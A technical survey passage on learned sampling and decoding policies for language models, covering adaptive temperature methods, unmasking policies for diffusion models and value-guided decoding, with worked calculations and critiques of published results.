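In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) train a sampling policy on comparisons between pairs of answers. Most readers can tell which of two explanations is clearer, but few could give either one a consistent score out of ten. The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model's token probabilities so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Latent preference optimisation keeps the language model fixed and instead makes the temperatures used for the better answer more likely to be chosen relative to those used for the worse one.

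A three-layer network reads the last hidden state of a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and gives a probability to each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The program writes 16 answers to each training prompt, drawing a temperature for each, and a scorer picks the best and the worst. If τ_c is the temperature behind the best ("chosen") answer and τ_r the one behind the worst ("rejected"), the loss is

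L = −log σ(β log P(τ_c) − β log P(τ_r))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference in brackets. At the start all six temperatures have a probability of 1/6, so this difference is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.223 once the chosen temperature is four times as likely as the rejected one. The loss takes into account which answer won, but not by how much. If both answers used the same temperature, the pair has no effect because the two terms cancel.

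On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the policy scored 81.59%, the same as greedy decoding. A fixed temperature of 0.6 scored 79.15% and a fixed temperature of 1.0 scored 78.32%. Greedy decoding was one of the six options, so the policy found the best fixed setting but did not improve on it. When the team trained on the chosen answers alone, the score fell to 78.92%. High temperatures had produced most of the best answers on every task, presumably because their answers vary the most, and a policy trained without the failed answers picks high temperatures too often.

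The method has more to offer when one system serves different kinds of request. The team trained a single policy on general instructions (from the UltraFeedback dataset), mathematics problems and requests for short stories. It learned low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories and mostly intermediate ones for general instructions. Within the general instructions, it chose 0 for a request to name the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1 for a story about a bitter rivalry. These are its win rates against each fixed temperature, in percent:

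| Fixed temperature | General instructions | Stories | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 50.7 | 54.2 |
| 0.2 | 53.4 | 57.3 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| 0.4 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| 0.6 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.8 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 |

On general instructions, the win rates run from about 51% to 55%. The test had 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the lead over a fixed 0.4 could be due to chance. For both stories and general instructions, the same reward model picked the training pairs and judged the test, so the win rates show that the policy raised that model's score, but people might not agree with its judgments. The team did not check the facts in any of the answers to general instructions.

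A version that chose a temperature at every token did worse. On general instructions it underperformed four of the six fixed temperatures. It did better on an artificial task, writing stories in which every sentence had to begin with the letters "Ab", where it learned an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest. Factual prose is somewhat similar in structure, since a date or a name leaves no freedom and the wording around it does, but dates and names appear in less predictable places.

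The loss may be part of the per-token version's problem. With one temperature per token, log P(τ) is a sum over the answer and falls as the answer gets longer. Suppose all six temperatures are equally likely, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 300. Before any training, log P(τ) is then 179 higher for the chosen answer. With β at 0.1, a common value in DPO, both the loss and its gradient are almost zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. If the chosen answer is the longer one, the gradient is at full strength. As the paper gives it, the loss would therefore make the policy learn mostly from pairs in which the longer answer won. That would suit readability poorly, because the shorter answer may often be the more readable one. Dividing each sum by the answer's length removes the initial imbalance.

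Preference pairs are the better choice when the judges are people, or when a scorer ranks answers well but its scores have no reliable scale. They also suit expensive judges, because the team generated its answers once, about 64,000 for the mixed training set, whereas policy-gradient training keeps generating and scoring new answers as the policy changes. However, 14 of every 16 answers go unused.

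### Learning from example texts

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, train a sampling policy called AutoDeco without reinforcement learning. It consists of two small networks, or heads, on top of a frozen model. At every token, one head predicts a temperature from the hidden state, and the other predicts a top-p from the hidden state and that temperature. The training texts are the models' own solutions to mathematics problems, with failed attempts filtered out, and this filtering is the only step that uses a reward. The loss at each position is the negative log probability of the text's next token under the predicted settings.

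This loss has to pass a gradient back to the top-p head, and ordinary top-p blocks it. In the toy vocabulary, changing top-p from 0.80 to 0.81 leaves the same two tokens in place, so the gradient is zero. During training, AutoDeco therefore replaces the cut-off with a soft mask. The program sorts the tokens from most to least likely and multiplies the probability of token i by

mᵢ = exp(−α · max(0, cᵢ − p))

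where cᵢ is the total probability of all tokens up to and including i, p is the predicted top-p, and α sets how steeply the mask falls. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The toy tokens have running totals of 0.665, 0.910 and 1. With p at 0.8 and α at 30, the value in the paper's illustration, their masks are 1, 0.037 and 0.002. Raising p to 0.81 now multiplies the second token's mask by 1.35, which gives the head something to learn from.

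The soft mask is stricter than ordinary top-p, the rule it replaces during training. Ordinary top-p keeps the token that crosses the threshold, while the soft mask penalises it. In the toy example, this gives the first token a probability of 0.986 under the soft mask and 0.731 under ordinary top-p. A program that returns to ordinary top-p after training would sample more loosely than the head was trained for. The difference is large only where one or two tokens hold most of the probability.

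Learning from example texts also biases the temperature. If the next token in the text is the one the model ranks first, the loss is lowest at a temperature of zero. Such tokens are common, so the team ignores a random share of them, for instance 60%. At uncertain positions, the loss can push the temperature far too high, so the team gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigned a reasonably high probability.

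The main comparison was with "default sampling", at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks and on four general ones, which cover science and general knowledge questions, programming and instruction following:

| Model | Mathematics, default | Mathematics, AutoDeco | General, default | General, AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
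| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.59 | 46.05 | 46.35 | 49.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.76 | 37.37 | 45.10 | 46.68 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.05 | 56.54 | 69.03 | 70.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.64 | 58.13 | 58.63 | 59.42 |

The general averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differ from the published ones. The paper reports 42.47 and 46.88 and highlights a gain of 4.4 points, but its own scores for the four benchmarks average 45.10 and 46.68, a gain of 1.6. Default sampling is also a weak baseline. For Llama-Nemotron-8B on the general benchmarks, AutoDeco leads default sampling by 3.4 points but leads greedy decoding, which scored 48.43, by only 1.3.

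A harder test compared AutoDeco with fixed settings that the team had tuned on the test questions, first the temperature in steps of 0.1 and then top-p. AutoDeco came within one point of them for every model and dataset. Nobody can tune on the test set in practice, so Wang and colleagues conclude that AutoDeco is better than any feasible manual tuning. That claim is too strong, because they did not compare it with settings tuned on separate questions from the same benchmark, as a careful developer would do. The result does show that AutoDeco can replace a search for each task. The best settings varied widely between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, they were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics competition, but 0.3 and 0.6 on a set of science questions.

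On one mathematics benchmark, using either head alone raised the score by about 3 to 3.5 points over default sampling, nearly as much as using both. A simpler version could leave out the top-p head and lose little.

AutoDeco is a good choice for a team that has plenty of verified text from its own model and serves many kinds of request. It needs only 400 training steps and adds 1% to 2% to generation time. For factual writing, the team could train the heads only on summaries that pass a fact-checker. The main drawback is that the loss weights every token equally, so a date counts no more than the comma after it, and training provides no signal about how serious a wrong date would be.

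### Training the model and the temperature together

When reinforcement learning trains the model's own weights, the temperature also affects how much the model can learn. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A higher temperature raises the chance that at least one answer solves a hard problem, as long as the text stays coherent.

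Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, learn the training temperature and discard the temperature policy afterwards. Their method, TAMPO, keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. At each training step it draws one temperature, and the model uses it to write eight answers to each prompt. Without generating more answers, TAMPO then calculates how likely each answer would have been at all ten temperatures. It raises the probability of temperatures that suit answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those that suit answers with a negative advantage.

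A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 44.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with TAMPO, compared with 42.6% for the best fixed training temperature and 42.8% for a temperature that rose steadily from 0.9 to 1.5. Every test used a temperature of 1.0, so the gain came entirely from better weights. The gain was also fragile. When the policy averaged its evidence over more training steps, the score fell to 41.6%, below the best fixed temperature.

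IntroLLM, from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, keeps its temperature policy after training. At each token, a small network reads the hidden state and decides whether to change the temperature at all. If so, it draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between the model and this network:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the program records every temperature and every token.
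2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the program turns the rewards into advantages.
3. The program updates the model's weights while it treats the recorded temperatures as constants.
4. It updates the temperature network while it treats the recorded tokens as constants, with the same advantages.

Alternating is meant to keep training stable, because the best temperature depends on the model's weights and the best weight update depends on the temperatures.

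A schedule needs no learned policy at all. Exploratory annealed decoding (EAD), which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, introduced, starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the answer grows:

Tₜ = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

Here t is the token's position, and d controls how fast the temperature falls and increases during training. With the team's usual settings, d is 525 after 100 training steps. The temperature is then 1.0 for the opening tokens, rises to close to 1.2 just after them, falls past 1.0 at about token 96 and reaches its floor of 0.1 at about token 390. The team reasons that early tokens decide the direction of an answer, while later ones fill in details. They support this with an inequality stating that uncertainty cannot rise, on average, from one token to the next. The inequality does not hold for text in general, since a text may open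 with a fixed greeting and only then allow a free choice of words. But the team did find that uncertainty fell with position on a set of exam questions.

Zhou and colleagues compared all these approaches on two small Qwen3 models and six mathematics benchmarks. The scores are average accuracy in percent:

| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature 0.6 | 27.72 | 37.63 |
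| Fixed temperature 1.0 | 28.88 | 38.50 |
| Fixed temperature 1.2 | 29.36 | 39.60 |
| EAD | 29.41 | 39.66 |
| TAMPO | 28.28 | 38.83 |
| IntroLLM | 30.47 | 40.91 |

IntroLLM beat the best fixed temperature by 1.1 and 1.3 points, and it beat EAD by almost the same margins. EAD was barely ahead of the fixed temperature of 1.2, though Zhou's team ran it with a differently shaped curve from the original. TAMPO fell behind the fixed 1.2 on both models, which contradicts Dang and colleagues' reported result. In the rerun, TAMPO could choose among more of its temperatures than its inventors recommend, and in their tests that change alone had lowered its score by 1.5 points.

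IntroLLM's lead may have causes other than a well-chosen temperature at each token. The best fixed temperature in the comparison was 1.2, the highest one tested, while IntroLLM could go up to 1.5, so a higher fixed temperature might have narrowed the gap. Each method also sampled in its own way during the tests, so the scores do not separate the effect of better weights from that of better decoding. Testing the trained IntroLLM model at a fixed temperature would have separated the two.

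When the network could not leave the temperature alone and had to draw a new one at every token, the larger model's average on three of the benchmarks fell from 50.80% to 47.87%, below the 49.42% it reached with one temperature per prompt. This agrees with the AutoCRAT result, in which changes at natural breaks worked better than changes at every token. By the end of training, IntroLLM's answers were 30% to 40% longer than those of the ordinary GRPO model, a side effect that would be unwelcome in a readability project.

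**Why top-p is left out.** TAMPO, IntroLLM and EAD all adjust only the temperature. Top-p causes trouble once the model's weights are in training. The policy gradient is derived for samples from the distribution that training updates. If the samples come from a different distribution, the program can correct for this with an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the sampler. For example, if the toy distribution is trained at a temperature of 1 but sampled at 0.5, the third token has a probability of 0.090 under the model in training and 0.016 under the sampler, so it gets a weight of about 5.7 on the rare occasions when it appears. Such large weights make the gradient noisy, and Yang and colleagues cap them. With the cap, EAD kept its advantage even when they judged it by the worst of 16 answers.

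Weighting cannot correct for a token that top-p has removed. With top-p at 0.8, the third toy token never appears, so training provides no evidence of whether it would have led to a better answer. Each remaining token gets a weight of 0.910, the share of the probability that top-p kept. Even if top-p removed only 1% of the probability at each step, the weights of a 300-token answer would multiply to 0.05.

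Training the truncated distribution directly brings back the problem of the logarithm of zero. The model's weights determine which tokens are kept, so an update can push a token from a recorded answer below the cut-off. The program can avoid this by storing the list of kept tokens at every step and reusing it, but the removed tokens are still never sampled.

Joint training makes sense for a team that already plans to train the weights and has a program that can check the answers. Zhou and colleagues advise caution in open-ended writing, where more exploration without a reliable check may produce more wrong statements. A team that wants to try this with little effort can start with a higher fixed temperature or EAD, since neither needs an extra network.

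### Choosing which gaps to fill

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of, say, 256 blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, a sampler chooses which predictions to keep, and the model runs again with those tokens in place. In the standard method, a kept token never changes. Filling many blanks per step is fast but risky, because the model predicts them independently. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit a pair of blanks, filling both blanks at once can produce "New Angeles".

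Most samplers for diffusion language models follow a hand-written rule. Fast-dLLM, a widely used one, fills every blank where the model's top prediction has a probability above a threshold. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) replaces the rule with a policy trained by GRPO. The diffusion model stays frozen and always fills a blank with its top prediction. The policy, a single-layer transformer, takes as input only the probability of the top prediction at each position, which positions are still blank, and the step number. For each blank, it outputs a probability of filling it at the current step.

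The reward combines accuracy with speed:

R = correctness × (1 − steps used / steps allowed)^α

With α at 1, a correct answer that takes 64 of 256 steps gets a reward of 0.75, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any speed. The team first tried subtracting a penalty for slowness instead. Two wrong answers that took 10 and 200 steps then scored −0.04 and −0.78, so the faster one had a positive advantage, and the policy learned to fill every blank at once. A reward that adds a readability bonus to a factuality score has the same weakness, because it gives more readable false answers a higher reward.

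When the model filled its text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, as is usual, the learned policy mostly matched Fast-dLLM. It did better when the model could fill any of the 256 positions from the start. At about 12 steps, the model solved around 50% of the GSM8K problems with the learned policy and at most 30% with the hand-written rules. With more steps, however, working in blocks was still more accurate. Policies trained on mathematics also did poorly on programming problems, and training on programming data closed only part of the gap. A threshold does not depend on training data, although its best value may differ between tasks.

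Sampling policies can also be trained with supervised learning. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, October 2026) compared ways of doing this, using recorded runs of Fast-dLLM to train small policies to predict which blanks were safe to fill early. Earlier methods counted a blank as safe as soon as the model's prediction matched the final text. In 28.7% of those cases, filling the blank early led to a state that the recorded run never reached, because another token should have come first. Counting a blank as safe only if filling it kept the run on its recorded path gave a better balance of speed and accuracy, mainly at high speeds.

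Sakurai and colleagues also tested which inputs the policy should use. The model's hidden states were a poor input on their own but useful alongside the top probabilities. On GSM8K, the combination took 42.1 steps to reach 98% of the accuracy of filling one blank at a time, compared with 52.9 steps for the probabilities alone. The finished policy was the fastest on GSM8K at every accuracy target when the model ran without caching. On harder mathematics and one of the programming benchmarks, it never reached the 98% target, while Fast-dLLM and another hand-written rule did. They could not include the policy from Jazbec and colleagues because no trained copy was public, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning or supervision works better.

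Both studies tested mathematics and programming, and the main gain was speed. A learned policy is worth trying for a team that already uses a diffusion model and would accept slightly less accuracy in exchange for faster answers. Factual writing usually needs the highest accuracy the model can give, so a hand-written rule with a cautious threshold is still the safer choice for it.

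## Reweighting each token with a learned estimate of future reward

Adding a bonus to a token's logit can rank the right date above a wrong one, which changing a sampling setting can't do. It is hard to decide which tokens should get a bonus, and how large, because a token's effect on the reward may only show many words later. Reinforcement learning theory gives the exact bonus for each token, and value-guided decoders approximate it with a trained value function.

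### The reward-tilted distribution

Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring text. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, that text may owe its score to an error in the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the frozen model. For a given prompt, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

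Both sums run over all complete texts y. The probability of y is p(y) under the frozen model and π(y) under the new policy, and r(y) is its reward. The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the penalty per unit of it.

To find the best π, *EXACT* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra unknown that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

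r(y) − β log( π(y) / p(y) ) − β + λ = 0

So log(π(y) / p(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every text, which gives

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all texts. Dividing each term by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and gives the reward-tilted distribution. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, so only differences in reward affect the probabilities.

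Suppose that a text has one token left to write, there are three candidates, and β is 0.5:

| Token | Frozen probability | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.895 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.486 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.10 |

The average reward rises from 0.41 to 0.57, and the second token becomes more likely than the first. Temperature cannot reorder tokens this way. In the framework of *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023), temperature only raises each probability to a power, while guidance multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward.

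In this example, the second token becomes more likely than the first once β falls below about 0.87. When β is 2, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. When β is 0.1, the second token's probability is 0.98.

### From whole texts to single tokens

Z has three terms when only one token is left, but for a complete answer it has one term for every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Generating the text token by token does not by itself remove the problem. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exact probability of the next token is a ratio of two sums over all possible continuations, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

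However, the same probability can also take the form of an average, and a network can learn to predict an average. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive the rule. If s is the text so far and v a candidate token, then

π*(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s, v ]

E averages over the complete texts that the frozen model would write after s and v. The corresponding value function is V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | s ], and the program adds V(s, v)/β to the logit of each candidate. If V were exact, sampling this way would produce each whole text y with probability π*(y). The only sum left to compute is the one over the vocabulary in the softmax.

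### Controlled Decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), by Mudgal, Lee and colleagues at Google, gave this approach its present form by connecting learned scorers of partial texts with the KL-penalised objective. FUDGE (2021) had already steered a frozen model with a classifier for partial texts, and PPO already trained a value network alongside the policy. Most developers deleted that network after training, which *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) criticised as wasteful.

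Their value function is simpler than the exact one. It is the average reward when the frozen model finishes the text, V(s) = E[ r | s ]. They tried two ways of training a network to predict it.

The first is regression on finished samples. The frozen model answers a prompt, the scorer rates the answer, and the network learns to predict that rating at each point in the answer from the text so far. A single rating is a noisy target because the same beginning can lead to different ratings. In the example above, it could receive 0.2, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on which token the model draws next. Squared error is lowest at the average rating, so with enough samples the prediction settles near 0.41.

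The second is temporal-difference learning, where the target is the average of the network's own estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. At the end of the text, the target is the actual reward instead. The estimated target is less noisy, but it is wrong whenever the network's estimates are wrong. The method can learn from any collection of scored texts, as long as the frozen model's probabilities are available during training.

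When the reward was the length of the answer, temporal-difference learning gave much less noisy predictions. On human preferences, both versions were weak, picking the preferred answer in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing.

ARGS, a 2024 method, skips the value function and applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues prove that this has no sound basis. The standard training loss, −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), contains only the scores of complete answers. A model that scores every unfinished answer 0 and every complete answer correctly therefore has a perfect loss, yet provides no guidance before the last token. Real reward models may score unfinished answers better than this, but their training doesn't require it.

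The effect can be severe. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B on general instructions and scored the results with a separate reward model. The model scored 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS, and between 3.13 and 5.53 with a value function trained on partial texts.

Rashid's team propose a different fix, called PARGS. They apply the standard loss to the beginnings of the two answers as well as to the full answers, assuming that the better answer has the better beginning. This is often false for an individual pair, because a bad mistake can follow a good beginning. Over many pairs, though, the score comes to reflect how likely a beginning is to lead to the preferred answer.

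Mudgal's team used their value function in two ways. Token-wise decoding adds V/β to the logits at every step. Block-wise decoding samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. With K at 6 and blocks of 32 tokens, a 300-token answer takes ten rounds and about 1,800 generated tokens. Best-of-50 would need 15,000, and the user would see nothing until all 50 answers were complete.

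When the reward was length, which is easy to predict, block-wise decoding with K = 6 matched best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger language model, token-wise guidance helped little. Block-wise guidance helped substantially, but it did not match best-of-n on this task or on summaries. Larger blocks worked better, up to the largest size tested, 32 tokens. One likely reason is that a noisy value function can rank whole phrases more reliably than single tokens. A block of 32 tokens is also roughly a sentence, which suits factual writing.

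### Accounting for later guidance

Controlled Decoding's average assumes that the frozen model will write the rest of the text alone, even though the value function will keep steering it. *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter with a choice between two openings. One always leads to a reward of 0.1. The other has a 5% chance of leading to a reward of 1 and otherwise leads to 0, for an average of 0.05. The first could be a vague but safe statement, and the second a sentence that gives a specific date, which the frozen model usually gets wrong.

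Controlled Decoding favors the safe opening because its average reward is higher. But after the second opening, guidance can steer the model to the right date, for a reward close to 1. If the two openings are equally likely and β is 0.1, the exact rule multiplies their probabilities by 2.7 and 1,102, so it chooses the second 99.8% of the time. Controlled Decoding multiplies them by 2.7 and 1.6, so it chooses the first 62% of the time. Strengthening the guidance by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 makes this worse, reducing Controlled Decoding's average reward from 0.44 to 0.17.

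The exact rule depends on the value function to identify the right date when the model is about to write it. If it cannot, the second opening has an average reward of only 0.05, half that of the safe one. This is a real risk for factual writing, because a small value network may encode fewer facts than the model it guides.

Q♯ approximates the exact rule by predicting the distribution of rewards instead of their average. For a pass/fail reward, the network only needs to predict c, the chance that the finished text will pass, and the factor for each token is 1 + c(e^(1/β) − 1). Because c doesn't depend on β, one network works for every β. When β is small, the factor is almost proportional to c, and the decoder samples almost entirely from the model's own answers that would pass. For a graded reward, such as the share of supported claims, the network can predict a histogram. Training is ordinary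 supervised learning, which avoids the instability of temporal-difference learning in large networks.

The table compares Q♯ with Controlled Decoding when a 1-billion-parameter network guides 8-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved when the model gives one answer per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
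|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s lead in accuracy over Controlled Decoding is small. The MATH test had only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, since Q♯ matched or exceeded Controlled Decoding's accuracy with less than half the divergence from the original model.

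The same network can also score complete answers. When it picked the best of eight unguided answers, accuracy was 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1, well above the 78.4% and 46.7% for one guided answer. Guidance therefore gives part of the benefit of best-of-n without generating eight full answers. The pass/fail design is also used in systems that search for information over many steps. *KARL* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter value model to predict success and uses it to choose between two candidates for each step.

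A value function trained only on text from the frozen model may also misjudge the unusual text that strong guidance produces. Q♯ addresses this by having the guided decoder write the first part of some training texts and the frozen model finish them. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the guided decoder write the whole text, then retrains the value function on the results, with four samples per prompt and two rounds of training. Retraining also reduces the problem of the two openings. With β at 0.1, Controlled Decoding still takes the second opening 38% of the time and then nearly always earns a reward of 1, so a retrained network would raise that opening's value from 0.05 to nearly 1. In the paper's dialogue tests, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the unguided ones in 77.5% of comparisons, though it may well have preferred some answers that contained errors.

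### The cost per token

A value function that reads one candidate token at a time needs a separate pass through its network for each. Decoders usually score only the ten or so most likely tokens, so a correct date outside that group gets no bonus. With ten candidates, the added computation, as a multiple of the base model's, is roughly ten times the value network's size divided by the base model's size. Rashid and colleagues calculated a multiple of 4.3 for GPT-2 Large but only 0.47 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, because their value network was about 20 times smaller than Llama 2. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base model's computation.

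By the same rule, a 1-billion-parameter network would add about 14% to a 70-billion-parameter model. A guide of that size raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. This makes value guidance more attractive for large models than for small ones.

A network that outputs the values of all tokens in one pass needs even less compute. When Zhou and colleagues tried this for Q♯, accuracy fell by about one point on both benchmarks. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) also needs only one extra pass. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small module and adds the module's scores to those of the frozen model. At the optimum, the module's scores equal the exact value function up to scale. *Drift* (2025) describes a simpler method that needs no separate value function. It tunes a small language model for the reward, then adds the resulting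 change in that model's logits to the large model's logits.

Operation counts can understate the delay because the two networks have to wait for each other at every step. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) timed two decoders that use a second language model rather than a value function. One took 2.8 times as long as the unguided model, and the other took 7 times as long.

**Guiding only some tokens.** Hu and colleagues apply the value function only where the frozen model is uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token distribution is above a threshold. A threshold of around 1.0 worked best. Their value network is as large as the language model, so guiding every token multiplies the computation by about ten. Guiding 20% of the tokens matched best-of-8 with about a quarter of the computation. Scores peaked when between 20% and 80% of tokens were guided, and guiding more sometimes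 lowered them.

This rule has a serious gap for factual writing, because a model can be confidently wrong. The example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, so the program would not have called the value network, and the first token would have remained the most probable. Hu's team acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects. A lower threshold would catch more of them but save less computation.

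They also changed the training loss so that only the average of the network's predictions over an answer, rather than every prediction, has to match the final reward. This is a looser constraint than a value function should have. For a reward of 0.6 and an answer of three tokens, predictions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 fit perfectly, but so do 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Even so, the change raised the score on general instructions from 3.13 to 5.53. The new network was also much better at detecting nonsense, repetition and empty filler inserted in the middle of an answer. None of those tests inserted a fluent false statement, which is what a factuality decoder most needs to detect.

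The study included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but the main measure was again a reward model's score rather than a check of the facts. That reward model came from the same series as the one used for training, so the two may make the same errors.

Cohen and colleagues reduce the extra computation during generation to almost nothing. They learn one number per token in the vocabulary and add the same numbers to the logits at every step. They estimate each number by averaging exp(r/β) over answers in which the token appeared, giving more weight to cases where the token was unlikely. The method outperformed the unguided model on mathematics and reasoning tests, and it works through any hosted service that accepts logit biases and returns token probabilities.

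A fixed correction is exact only if each token deserves the same bonus in every context. The paper proves a minimum gain for cases where this is nearly true, but for a 300-token answer with a pass/fail reward, the guaranteed gain is positive only if the error in the logit corrections, taken over the whole vocabulary, stays below about 0.04. Real text is unlikely to meet that condition, so the benchmark results are better evidence. The method might suit readability, because favouring "use" over "utilise" makes sense in almost any context. It is of little use for factual accuracy, because whether a token like "1848" is correct depends on the sentence.

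### Value guidance compared with retraining the weights

PPO with a KL penalty aims at the same reward-tilted distribution, but it changes the model's weights to get there. Rashid and colleagues compared both routes on summaries of Reddit posts, written by GPT-2 Large and scored by a separate reward model:

| Method | Weights | Answers per prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | Frozen | 1 | −0.11 |
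| Controlled Decoding | Frozen | 1 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Retrained | 1 | 0.81 |
| ARGS | Frozen | 1 | 1.57 |
| Best-of-10 | Frozen | 10 | 2.20 |
| PARGS | Frozen | 1 | 2.36 |
| PPO | Retrained | 1 | 2.41 |

The standard errors are between 0.19 and 0.33, so the last three methods are effectively tied. With larger models, GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to PARGS's in 59% of comparisons on dialogue, but preferred PARGS's in 65% on a broader set of instructions. Best-of-10 had the highest average reward on both.

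Retraining can also fail where guidance succeeds. The Q♯ paper tests a puzzle in which several paths lead from a central point and the model has to write the path that reaches a given goal. Ordinary training teaches the model to pick a first step at random and then follow that path. REINFORCE did not correct this, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding solved nearly every puzzle, since a value function only had to learn which first step leads to the goal. The puzzle is artificial, but it isolates a mistake caused by a single early token, similar to a wrong name at the start of a summary.

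Training a value network takes relatively little compute. Hu's team used about 117,000 scored answers and a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Rashid's team needed about two hours on four smaller ones. Retraining the language model's weights requires computing gradients through the entire model, and PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training. However, a retrained model needs no more compute to run than the original, while a guided one needs extra compute for every token it writes. A service that handles millions of similar requests with one fixed reward is therefore better off retraining. Guidance suits smaller volumes and cases where fine-tuning is "infeasible or computationally expensive" (Wu, 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*).

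Guidance is also much easier to adjust, because an operator can change its strength for each request through β, while a retrained model needs a new training run for each strength. But guidance that is too strong can reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, strong Controlled Decoding moved the model so far from its original distribution that accuracy fell below the unguided level, though Q♯ was much more stable.

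The value network can sometimes work with models other than the one it was built for. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-n.

Rewards can be combined with the same flexibility. In one of Mudgal's experiments, guidance towards helpful and harmless answers also made them longer. Subtracting some of the value for length brought the length back to normal, but the answers then won fewer comparisons. A decoder for factual, readable text could likewise combine two value functions, giving readability more weight for a patient leaflet than for a specialist's report. Adding values in this way is mathematically sound for Controlled Decoding, which uses averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It only approximates the exact value function for the combined reward, because the logarithm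 of an average exponential does not add up in this way.

Each additional value function requires more passes per token. *Merge and Guide* (2025) avoids this by merging the weights of several value networks into one. It is also difficult to balance the rewards by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets the trade-off between a reward and a cost to satisfy a safety constraint. The same idea would suit a project that maximizes readability while keeping unsupported claims below a fixed limit.

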